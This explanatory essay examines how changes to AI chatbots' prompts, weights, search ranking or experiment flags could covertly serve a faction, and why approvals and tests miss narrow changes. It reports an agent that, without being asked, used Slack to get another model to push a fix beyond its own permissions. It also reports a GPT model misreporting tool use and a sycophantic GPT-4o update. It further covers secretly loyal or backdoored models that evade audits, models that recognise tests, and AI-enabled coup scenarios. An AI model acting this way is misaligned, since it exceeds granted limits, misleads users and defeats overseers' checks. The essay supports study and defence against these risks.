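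An incident at Anthropic shows why a list of permissions can be incomplete. One of its agents investigates alerts and can only write documents, post in company channels and read production logs. After a model upgrade, without being asked, it used Slack to tell another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review step caught the request, and Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to account for its access to other agents. Likewise, a company that wants to know which employees can change a setting has to count those who can direct an agent with permission to change it.

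### Emergency changes

It is even less clear who may approve a change in an emergency. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic said that if it couldn't immediately patch a new jailbreak, it would keep the ability to adjust the model's prompting to reinforce safety limits. It planned to send edge cases to human reviewers but did not say who would approve the prompt change. Clinton's rule for software faults is clearer. The agent that investigates an incident may draft a fix but can't deploy it, and a separate system of agents and human reviewers has to take over.

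xAI's 2026 framework allows the company to shut down a system temporarily if leaving it running would materially increase a risk. The company assigns "risk owners" but doesn't say whether one of them could order a shutdown alone. It also hasn't said whether the monitoring team it promised in 2025 may edit prompts, or who approved the quick reversals that February and May.

The table grades the public evidence that a second person must approve changes to each part at Anthropic or xAI. "Documented" means a company has described such a rule for that part. "Plausible" means a published rule for similar changes would probably cover it, and "unknown" means nothing public shows whether one employee could change the part alone. Other developers may have stricter or looser rules.

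| Part | Control that companies describe | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A second person authorizes each request for access, which then expires | Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3 | Documented for access; unknown for starting a training run |
| Program code | AI agents review changes; people approve changes to critical codebases | Clinton | Documented, but only critical code needs a second person |
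| System prompt | xAI: code review, with further checks promised. Anthropic: tests and review tools | xAI's statement in Bloomberg Law; Anthropic's 2026 account of the Claude Code faults | Documented at xAI, where it failed in May 2025; plausible at Anthropic |
| Safety classifier | Retraining, validation and testing, with no named approver | 2024 plans published by Anthropic | Plausible |
| Classifier threshold | None known | None; the contractor case shows only that one switch can disable a filter | Unknown |
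| Routing | The security team reviews infrastructure changes | Non-binding 2024 plans published by Anthropic | Plausible |
| Alias | None known | None | Unknown |
| Reasoning effort, sampling settings and experiment flags | None known | None | Unknown |
| Retrieval sources | None known | None; the February 2025 edit restricted sources through the prompt | Unknown |
| Tool permissions | Strict limits on Anthropic's internal agents; none known for customers' tools | Clinton | Unknown |
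| Logging | A central record of internal agents' actions; none known for changes to user logs | Clinton | Unknown |

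## Which changes could serve a faction?

Most of the faulty changes that companies have disclosed made a service worse for everybody and helped nobody. The caching bug in Claude Code made a programming tool forgetful, which benefited no politician or investor. But the February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt helped two named men by telling the chatbot to ignore sources critical of them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls an attack "sabotage" if it degrades a model and "subversion" if it makes the model advance the attacker's interests.

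Whether a change could serve a faction can depend on which users it affects. An engineer who lowers reasoning effort for all users only makes the product worse, but lowering it just for the accounts of one candidate's campaign staff benefits the rival candidate.

### Five properties

Five properties make a change useful to a faction. Reach is the number of people whose answers the change alters. Precision is how narrowly its author can choose the subject, beneficiary or audience. Stealth is how hard the change is for users, colleagues and automated tests to detect. Persistence is how long the change lasts before an update or a complaint leads to its removal. Deniability is whether the author, if caught, could give a believable innocent reason for it.

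Nobody has measured these properties across the full range of production changes, so the scores below are judgments. The order puts precision first because a change that can't favor a specific beneficiary mostly just causes damage.

| Part | Reach | Precision | Difficulty of noticing | Persistence | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Retrieval sources and ranking | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
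| System prompt | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Safety classifier, new category | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Routing | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Tool permissions | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Classifier threshold | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Alias | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reasoning effort and sampling settings | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
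| Logging | High | Low | High | High | High |

Changes to the weights rank highest because every product built on a model inherits them. Training can also be very precise. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favor one politician under narrow conditions. Outside tests detected this only when the testers already knew which politician, and seldom even then. Deniability is only medium because the planted examples remain in the training data, where someone could find them. The weights would also be the hardest part for a single employee to change alone.

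Changing how search results are ranked is nearly as useful to a faction and far easier. A small bonus for some sites looks like the routine tuning that search engineers do every week. It affects only answers that involve a search, but Anthropic's tests suggest that most answers to election questions do.

An edit to a system prompt reaches everyone who uses the product, and it can name a person or a subject. But it's written in plain language, so anyone who reads it can see what it's for, as Grok's users did in February 2025. System prompts feature in most known cases of political steering, perhaps partly because steering is easiest to catch there.

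A faction could add a classifier category to block a subject in the name of safety, though a new category tends to catch neighboring subjects too. Tampering with the classifier's training might work better. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples gave a constitutional classifier a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. The classifier's resistance to attack fell so little that testers could have missed the difference.

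Routing can give chosen people a weaker or stricter model, but it can't slant answers unless a slanted model already exists. Changing an alias has the same limit, and it moves everyone to the other model at once. Removing a tool can hurt the people who depend on it. They notice quickly, but whoever removed it can plausibly cite security. Changes to thresholds, reasoning effort and temperature affect whole categories of answers, so they score low on precision.

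The low scores are the least certain, because an experiment flag can apply almost any setting to selected accounts. A company whose staff can freely target flags should raise all of these scores. Logging belongs in the table, even though it doesn't change the model's answers, because missing records make every other change harder to trace.

The ranking also depends on the faction's plans. A faction that cares only about the last weekend before an election doesn't need a lasting change, so a prompt edit could serve it better than months of work on the weights.

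### Davidson on coups and secret loyalties

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and several co-authors give the most detailed account of why a faction would want such control. They start from the fact that seizing power has always taken many people. Soldiers and officials have to carry out orders, and a coup can fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed one leader, the leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials.

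The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, covers three routes to such a coup. An institution's AI systems could openly answer only to its leader, they could appear neutral but secretly serve someone, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The interview puts the likelihood at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, an informed guess about something that has never happened.

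A 2026 paper by Kwon, Davidson and colleagues, summarized in the research agenda, examines how a change could secretly serve a faction. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and hasn't disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The loyalty might switch on only when the model sees a certain phrase, or the model might look for opportunities in every conversation. Its actions can be fixed in advance or left to its own judgment. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one flaw into one program, while a model with a broad loyalty would act like the actor's devoted and patient employee.

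The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* acknowledges that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle open loyalties, such as those written into a company's published rules for its model. Secret loyalties need technical defenses because their makers design them to escape that scrutiny. The paper and the agenda both mention Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's views as an example of what such loyalty could look like, though the agenda notes that the habit may not have been deliberate.

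Kwon and colleagues ask developers to treat the training process as a security problem and apply "zero-trust" rules to it, under which nobody, explicitly including executives, gets access because of rank. They also want safety audits to check whether a model is loyal to anyone on a list of likely beneficiaries. They recommend that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from a source other than the company being tested. Banerjee and Aarne add logs that staff can't alter, programs for detecting insider threats, and exercises in which intelligence agencies attack the developers' systems to find weaknesses.

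These controls mostly protect training. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data above every other route, which makes sense for a foreign government that can't log in to a company's configuration store, but an employee who can log in has less reason to poison the data. Banerjee and Aarne also consider plain ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. But developers usually run those evaluations before release, so they can miss bias introduced by a later production change.

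A slanted chatbot is also a long way from a coup. Today's chatbots don't command soldiers, though some AI systems now support military targeting. For now, a faction could use a public chatbot to influence opinion, an effect researchers have measured repeatedly.

### How far a chatbot can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted about nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

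A change to the prompt made the chatbot 27 percent more persuasive with the same weights, but also less truthful. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80 to 60 percent when researchers told it to concentrate on facts.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so a faction would gain little from a different pitch for every voter. Precision would matter more for choosing the subject and avoiding attention. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. At that rate, a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points, so a change in the final week of a campaign would have more effect than the same change in the spring.

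People hold firmer opinions about candidates than about most policies, and chatbots change those opinions less. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which 2,306 US citizens talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Most of the movement came from people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. Experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025 gave similar results.

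Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48 percent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. The advantage seems to come from speed. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short as a debater's, and as slowly, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

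All of these models were openly trying to win an argument, and a faction's chatbot would probably be subtler. The closest test is an older and much smaller study. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling them that it might be biased. All three versions had the same weights, and the slant came only from text added before each message, much as a company could do with a system prompt.

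In one task, people played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and then asked the chatbot for feedback. On average, Democrats who got the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The city was imaginary, so most people had no reason to stick to their first division, and they would surely change a real budget less.

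Suppose 2,000,000 people vote in the invented governor's race, a tenth of them ask the chatbot about it, and a slant persuades a net 1 percent of those to switch sides. Those 2,000 switches would move the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, because each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. This would decide only a very close race, but a chatbot answers questions about every race at once, and some will be close.

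### Would users notice, and would they leave?

People have caught crude political changes quickly. Grok's "white genocide" replies lasted several hours, and its praise of Hitler lasted less than a day. These cases don't show that most such changes come to light, because the public knows only about the ones that did. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault lasted 30 days even though nobody was trying to hide it.

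A small, steady slant is much harder to see. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 question templates, and scored how favorable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their own makers than to the other companies, and differences this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this bias.

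xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means that a model always excuses its own company and always condemns the others. In one of the paper's examples, a customer had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 advised the user to keep the subscription and not change anything significant. That advice is defensible by itself, and no single reader could tell that it was part of a pattern.

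Another objection is that competition punishes a biased model, because people stop trusting it or switch to another. This objection has some merit. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held. Some first read a warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut the chatbot's effect by 28 percent, and 22 percent of people who read it reversed their view, compared with 34 percent of those who did not.

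A biased chatbot therefore kept most of its influence even when people distrusted it. In Fisher's experiment, noticing the bias made no difference, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign who noticed it.

Competition may also reward a slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gave people a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, and 88.8 percent of liberals and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the one that leaned their way. Users may leave a product that is biased against their side, but bias in their favor looks to them like good service. A faction might therefore lose no customers by slanting a product toward views its audience already holds.

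The objection about intent is the most serious, because ordinary product decisions also favor somebody. Choosing a news partner helps that partner, and a rule against discussing candidates' private lives helps candidates with something to hide. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that three models leaned toward Joe Biden in conversations with American voters, and that neutral voters' shifts were correlated with that lean, which could have arisen without anyone ordering it. Finke and Casper leave open whether companies deliberately taught their models to treat the companies leniently, did so by accident through other choices, or got a result that nobody wanted.

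An approver can ask whether the author would accept the same change with the names reversed. This is more workable than requiring proof of bad intent, because an approver who needed that proof would hardly ever refuse a change. If an engineer adds a bonus for one candidate's blog, the approver can ask for a test of a version that favors the opponent's blog, then compare the answers. This works well for named people and parties, but less well for a rule such as "distrust the mainstream media", which names no beneficiary and still helps some politicians more than others.

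### When the owner gives the order

A rogue employee breaks the company's rules, so those rules support a second person who refuses to approve the change. An owner who orders the same change may not be breaking any rule. In 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk has long promoted.

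Multi-party approval might not have stopped this, because both engineers who signed the edit would have worked for the man who wanted it. AI reviewers may be no more independent. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) had eight leading models recommend investments for a fictional company in 5,757 trials, and the recommendations leaned toward the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without any instruction to do so. Recommending investments differs from reviewing prompts, but a company should test AI agents for this bias before replacing human approvers with them.

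An owner's order can be legitimate. Newspaper owners have set editorial lines for centuries, and a company may reasonably want a chatbot that lectures people less. Such an order becomes a problem when users believe the assistant is neutral. An owner also needs less secrecy than a rogue employee, because the owner doesn't have to deceive the staff. The system prompt is therefore more attractive to an owner than its scores in the table suggest.

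Of the common remedies, only outside approval could stop an owner's change before it reaches users. The owner would have to give up some power in advance, through a contract or the company's charter, or a law would have to take it away. The outside body would also have to use its power, which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not done for the August 2026 risk report. Because outsiders couldn't examine every edit to a product that changes daily, they would need a short list of the changes that matter most, such as instructions that name politicians or parties.

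Public logs can weaken the effect of a change, though they don't prevent it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot instructed to change their minds on a policy and to hide that goal. The bot moved opinions by 12.6 points. A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw the bot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

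That is a large reduction for a few lines of text, but half of the effect remained, and the researchers showed people the instructions before the chat. Far fewer people would see a file in a code repository, which is where xAI publishes Grok's prompts. Its readers are mostly reporters and researchers, but it is still very useful to them. *The New York Times* could compare Grok's politics over time because it had the older prompts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that a disclosure depends on what the company chooses to report, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A log of prompts would not show a change to ranking or routing.

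A published behavior specification gives outsiders a standard to test a model against. OpenAI's says that the model must "never attempt to steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Finke and Casper could quote that line next to results showing that OpenAI's models played down the company's controversies. The specification hadn't prevented the bias, but it made the results evidence of a broken promise rather than just a complaint about tone. An owner can rewrite a published specification, but only in public view. This fits the view of Kwon and colleagues that the public has a better chance against open loyalties than secret ones.

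Protecting staff who refuse an order, or who report one to an outside body, preserves the check that Davidson worries AI will remove. This protection requires few resources and applies to every kind of change, because an employee usually has to make the edit. It is weak by itself, since an owner can ask another engineer, and it will weaken further as AI agents write and approve more of the changes. It also supports the other remedies. For example, an owner who controls the public log can leave out an order, and the employee who carried it out may be the only person able to report the omission.

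## Why can tests miss a change aimed at a few people or topics?

A change that slants a model's answers about one governor's race affects only those answers. Companies usually check a change with aggregate evaluation, running a broad set of prompts and reporting the average score. Users mostly ask about other things, so a set of prompts that resembles real use may contain no question about the race.

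### The arithmetic of a random sample

Let $p$ be the share of requests that a change affects, and $n$ the number of prompts in a test, drawn at random from the same traffic. Each prompt has a chance of $1-p$ of falling outside the change, so the whole test misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the change affects 1 request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts misses it about 90 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request, the company needs about 30,000 prompts. In general, a change that affects a fraction $p$ of requests requires about $3/p$ prompts, because the chance that $n$ prompts include no affected request is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 5 percent.

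| Share of requests affected | Chance that 1,000 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 299,572 |

At the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 messages a day, 1 in 10,000 is 100 answers a day, or 3,000 in the month before an election.

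The average score is even less likely to reveal the change. At worst, every affected answer goes from a pass to a fail, which lowers the pass rate by 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts and a pass rate of 80 percent, the standard error (the typical size of the random variation in the average) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The noise is more than 100 times as large as the effect. Shrinking the standard error to half the effect would take 64 million prompts.

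Even when a test includes an affected request, the grader still has to recognize the answer as slanted. If the grader spots one slanted answer in ten, a change that affects 1 request in 10,000 is as hard to find as one that affects 1 in 100,000 would be if the grader spotted every slanted answer. The test then needs about 300,000 prompts.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates from a sample of live traffic that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The estimate is reassuring about ChatGPT in general, but it could be just as low if every answer about one governor's race were slanted, as long as few enough people asked about it.

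Safety researchers face the same problem with rare dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behavior, even when that probability is far below 1 percent. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so researchers can extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the misuse cases.

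Extrapolating from test results assumes that test prompts and live requests come from the same source, and it suits failures that have a small chance of occurring on many prompts. A slant on one race has no chance of occurring on a prompt about cooking, so a test without questions about the race gives researchers no trend to extrapolate.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried much larger samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut off real conversations after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. They compared this method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the categories that both covered. When the rate of a misbehavior later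 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54 percent of the time.

The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if its rate was at least about 3 in 100,000. They warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The formula gives a 90 percent chance of missing it, the same as for a test of 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

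Their worst forecast was for GPT-5.4 sometimes using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause this time was differences between the test and live environments. Misbehavior rates also often varied more during a single release than between releases, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of system prompt updates made during a release.

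### Changes that switch on somewhere else

An experiment flag can limit a change to one country, one type of account or one period. If every test runs outside those limits, $p$ is zero, so the chance that all $n$ tests miss the change, $(1-p)^n$, is 1 however large $n$ is. Suppose a flag applies the 0.05 ranking bonus for campaign sites only to free accounts in one state, from the Friday before the election until the polls close. An engineer who tests from a staff account, from another state or on the day before the flag takes effect sees the ordinary ranking every time.

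Even careful tests leave out whole groups of users. The replay by Williams and colleagues excluded employees, business accounts, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They state these exclusions openly, and some protect privacy. But the replay would not cover a change limited to business accounts.

Staged rollout doesn't help much either. If the invented service first releases a change to 1 percent of its traffic, the new version handles 10,000 messages a day. If 1 in 10,000 messages concerns the race, the new version receives an average of one such message a day, and the voter who sent it would have to notice the slant and complain.

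Behavior can also become concentrated in one group of users without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors without any drop in test scores. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check, and they found that its use had risen by 175 percent.

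Months later, OpenAI found that responses in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin." The word was nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. A training reward meant to encourage the personality had favored creature metaphors, and the habit had spread to responses outside that personality. The word was harmless and easy to count once somebody suspected it, but a slant toward one candidate would probably have no single word to count.

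Even without a flag, a trained model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a good reason to use them in tests.

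### The flattering GPT-4o update

Tests can miss even a change that reaches everyone if none of them measures what changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past OpenAI's tests.

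The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, results on the standard test sets were generally good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the good test results.

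The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see problems in the model's behavior. The company edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because people often like it. It would be just as poor against a political slant that matched what an audience already believed, since many users prefer a chatbot that shares their politics. OpenAI has since promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics are good, to add sycophancy tests, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

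Other tests have had similar gaps. Anthropic's initial tests missed the harm from Claude Code's word limit. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with an update that relied on a field its tests had not properly checked.

### Auditors who did not know the beneficiary

The GPT-4o update was an accident that users noticed within days. Lamerton and Roger examined a deliberately narrow change in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged harmful acts that helped one particular politician when talking with users who showed extreme views, and did so in about 70 percent of those test conversations. The rate was at most 1 percent when the politician was someone else, and at most 2.5 percent when the user didn't show extreme views. In ordinary chats, the models' answers were almost the same as before.

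The researchers then audited the models from the outside, using five questioning techniques and giving auditors several levels of prior knowledge. At the lowest level, auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they knew that a model might be secretly loyal to someone, and at the third, they also knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. Auditors at these three levels got 3,150 answers from all the altered models combined, and none revealed the loyalty.

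Giving the auditor the politician's name helped a little. The best result was 17 percent, from asking one of the models directly, and most combinations of model and technique still found nothing. An automated auditing agent that held whole conversations with the models could reliably tell them from unaltered ones only once it knew both the politician and the conditions. Even then, the unaltered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, so an auditor could easily have accused the wrong model.

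The study was limited to small models and one extreme scenario. Each technique used ten prompts, three times each, and 30 answers can easily miss a behavior that occurs a few percent of the time. Even a rate of almost 10 percent is consistent with finding nothing. The auditors did not look inside the models, as a company can with its own, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that doing so may work better. A milder change, such as a slight preference for one candidate, might come up in more conversations and give auditors more chances to see it, but each instance would be easier to overlook.

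An auditor could in principle test every possible beneficiary under every plausible condition. With 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 audits of each pair, that takes 20,000 audits. The researchers consider such a search impractical unless the auditor first narrows the list. Narrowing it to the four candidates in one race reduces the total to 1,600 audits.

### Choosing the questions

A targeted test raises $p$ by devoting more of its questions to subjects a faction might care about. If 1 in 100 test prompts is about the governor's race, instead of 1 in 10,000, a test of about 300 prompts will very likely include at least one.

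OpenAI's political test has about 500 prompts, with five phrasings for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Anthropic has reported political bias results for each of its models since February 2025, using pairs of prompts that approach the same subject from opposing sides. According to the eWeek article *Anthropic*, the company ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96 percent.

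An average over 150 topics can hide a slant on one of them. A system perfectly fair on 149 topics and completely one-sided on the last would lose only two-thirds of a point out of 100. Each topic therefore needs its own score. When Chishti and colleagues compared Claude models by category, code for databases and logins held steady while answers in a structured data format got worse. They propose a pass mark for each category, so that a good result in one can't make up for a failure in another. In their small trial, they chose the pass marks by intuition.

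These tests also cover only what their designers thought of. OpenAI started with American English. It drew its topics from national party platforms and prominent cultural issues, so a state race might not appear. It also left out behavior tied to web search because separate systems choose the sources, so its tests would miss the ranking bonus for campaign sites. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes an Anthropic post acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

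### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Deciding whether one answer is biased is hard, but it is much easier to see whether it differs from the answer that the old version gave. A company can send the same prompts to the old and new versions, label each answer (for example, as a pass or a fail) and calculate a drift statistic:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of prompts whose label changed}}{n}$$

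Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, 15 go from fail to pass and 15 go from pass to fail. The average score doesn't change, but $D$, the share of prompts whose result changed, is 3 percent. If the 15 new failures all concern the governor's race, anyone who reads the list of changed answers will see that pattern.

The comparison also reduces noise because both versions answer the same questions. In this example, the standard error of the change in the average is about 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 points if each version had received its own random prompts. Some answers will still change by chance, as Larsen's experiment with repeated requests showed, so the company should first compare the old version with itself. If that gives a drift of 2 percent, only about 1 percentage point of the 3 percent is likely to come from the change.

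Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a company to update its documentation when its system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold. Their example thresholds are only illustrations. They warn that a company could keep answers stable on the fixed prompts while letting them drift on others. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

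Two models can be compared without choosing labels in advance. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested methods for describing how two models differ, and found that a language model did this about as well as a more complicated method based on the models' internal activity. Such comparisons can help find changes nobody thought to test for, but the prompts still have to touch on the affected subject.

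Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* deals with rarity more directly, by exaggerating the difference between versions. Before the system picks each word, it adjusts the word's score:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Amplification exaggerates the effect of training by adding $\alpha$ times the change in each word's score to its new score. If training raised a word's score from 0 to 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1, the amplified score is 1. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trained a very small model on data that included some bad medical advice. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about 1 time in 10,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. Testers need about $3/p$ answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs with probability $p$, so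 amplification reduced the number needed from 30,000 to about 90.

Goodfire warns that the method can't measure how common a behavior is, because it makes everything it finds look more frequent than it is. The same formula could in principle compare one model under two system prompts, but Goodfire tested only changes made by training.

Researchers can also look for differences inside the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* found internal traces of narrow training in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. But *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* found that such traces weaken when developers mix ordinary chat data into the training data, so they may be fainter after realistic training than in lab experiments.

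### Reading the change itself

For most production changes, a reviewer can read the cause directly. The conditions for the flag that hides the ranking bonus from every test, such as free accounts, one state and the dates, must appear somewhere in the configuration. A reviewer who reads them can set up a test account that meets them and ask a few questions about the race instead of running 30,000 random prompts.

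Nobody can tell what a change to the weights does by reading the weights, but staff can examine the training data and rewards behind it. Lamerton and Roger had a small Claude model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they looked. When planted examples made up an eighth of the data, 5 of the 7 conversations with the worst rating were planted. When they made up a thirty-second, 1 of 3 was. These numbers are very small, and the researchers expect that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that passes. Still, they found planted conversations this way without anyone naming the politician, which never happened in the audits. OpenAI traced its goblin references similarly, by checking which rewards favored them and then searching the training data, though by then it knew which words to search for.

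Someone reading a change can also miss problems, because parts that look harmless alone can do harm together, as they did in the GPT-4o update and in Grok's retired instructions. Testing the assembled system can catch these problems, but a reader is more likely to notice a condition that limits the change to a few people or topics. An approver therefore needs the full text of the change, including every rule about who receives it, and the old and new answers to the same questions, asked from the accounts the change will reach.

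## What did the CrowdStrike outage show about exempting configuration?

Approvers see only the changes that a company's rules send them. Many companies apply lighter rules to configuration, the data that controls how software runs, because staff change it often and consider it less dangerous than code. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a small configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

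### Two release channels

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a customer's computers for signs of an attack, using a program called a sensor that runs on each one. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything but a failure crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. One was to release a new version, which contained the program code and the AI models that run on the customer's computer. Engineers put each version through automated and manual tests, used it inside CrowdStrike, released it to early adopters and then offered it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

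The other channel carried Rapid Response Content, files of patterns that the sensor compares with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike stress-tested each new type of pattern once, then relied mainly on a program called the Content Validator to check each file. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, testified that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each to all customers in one session, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). Customers couldn't delay these updates, so running an older version of the sensor didn't protect them from a bad pattern file that the older version could read.

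### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new pattern type for detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

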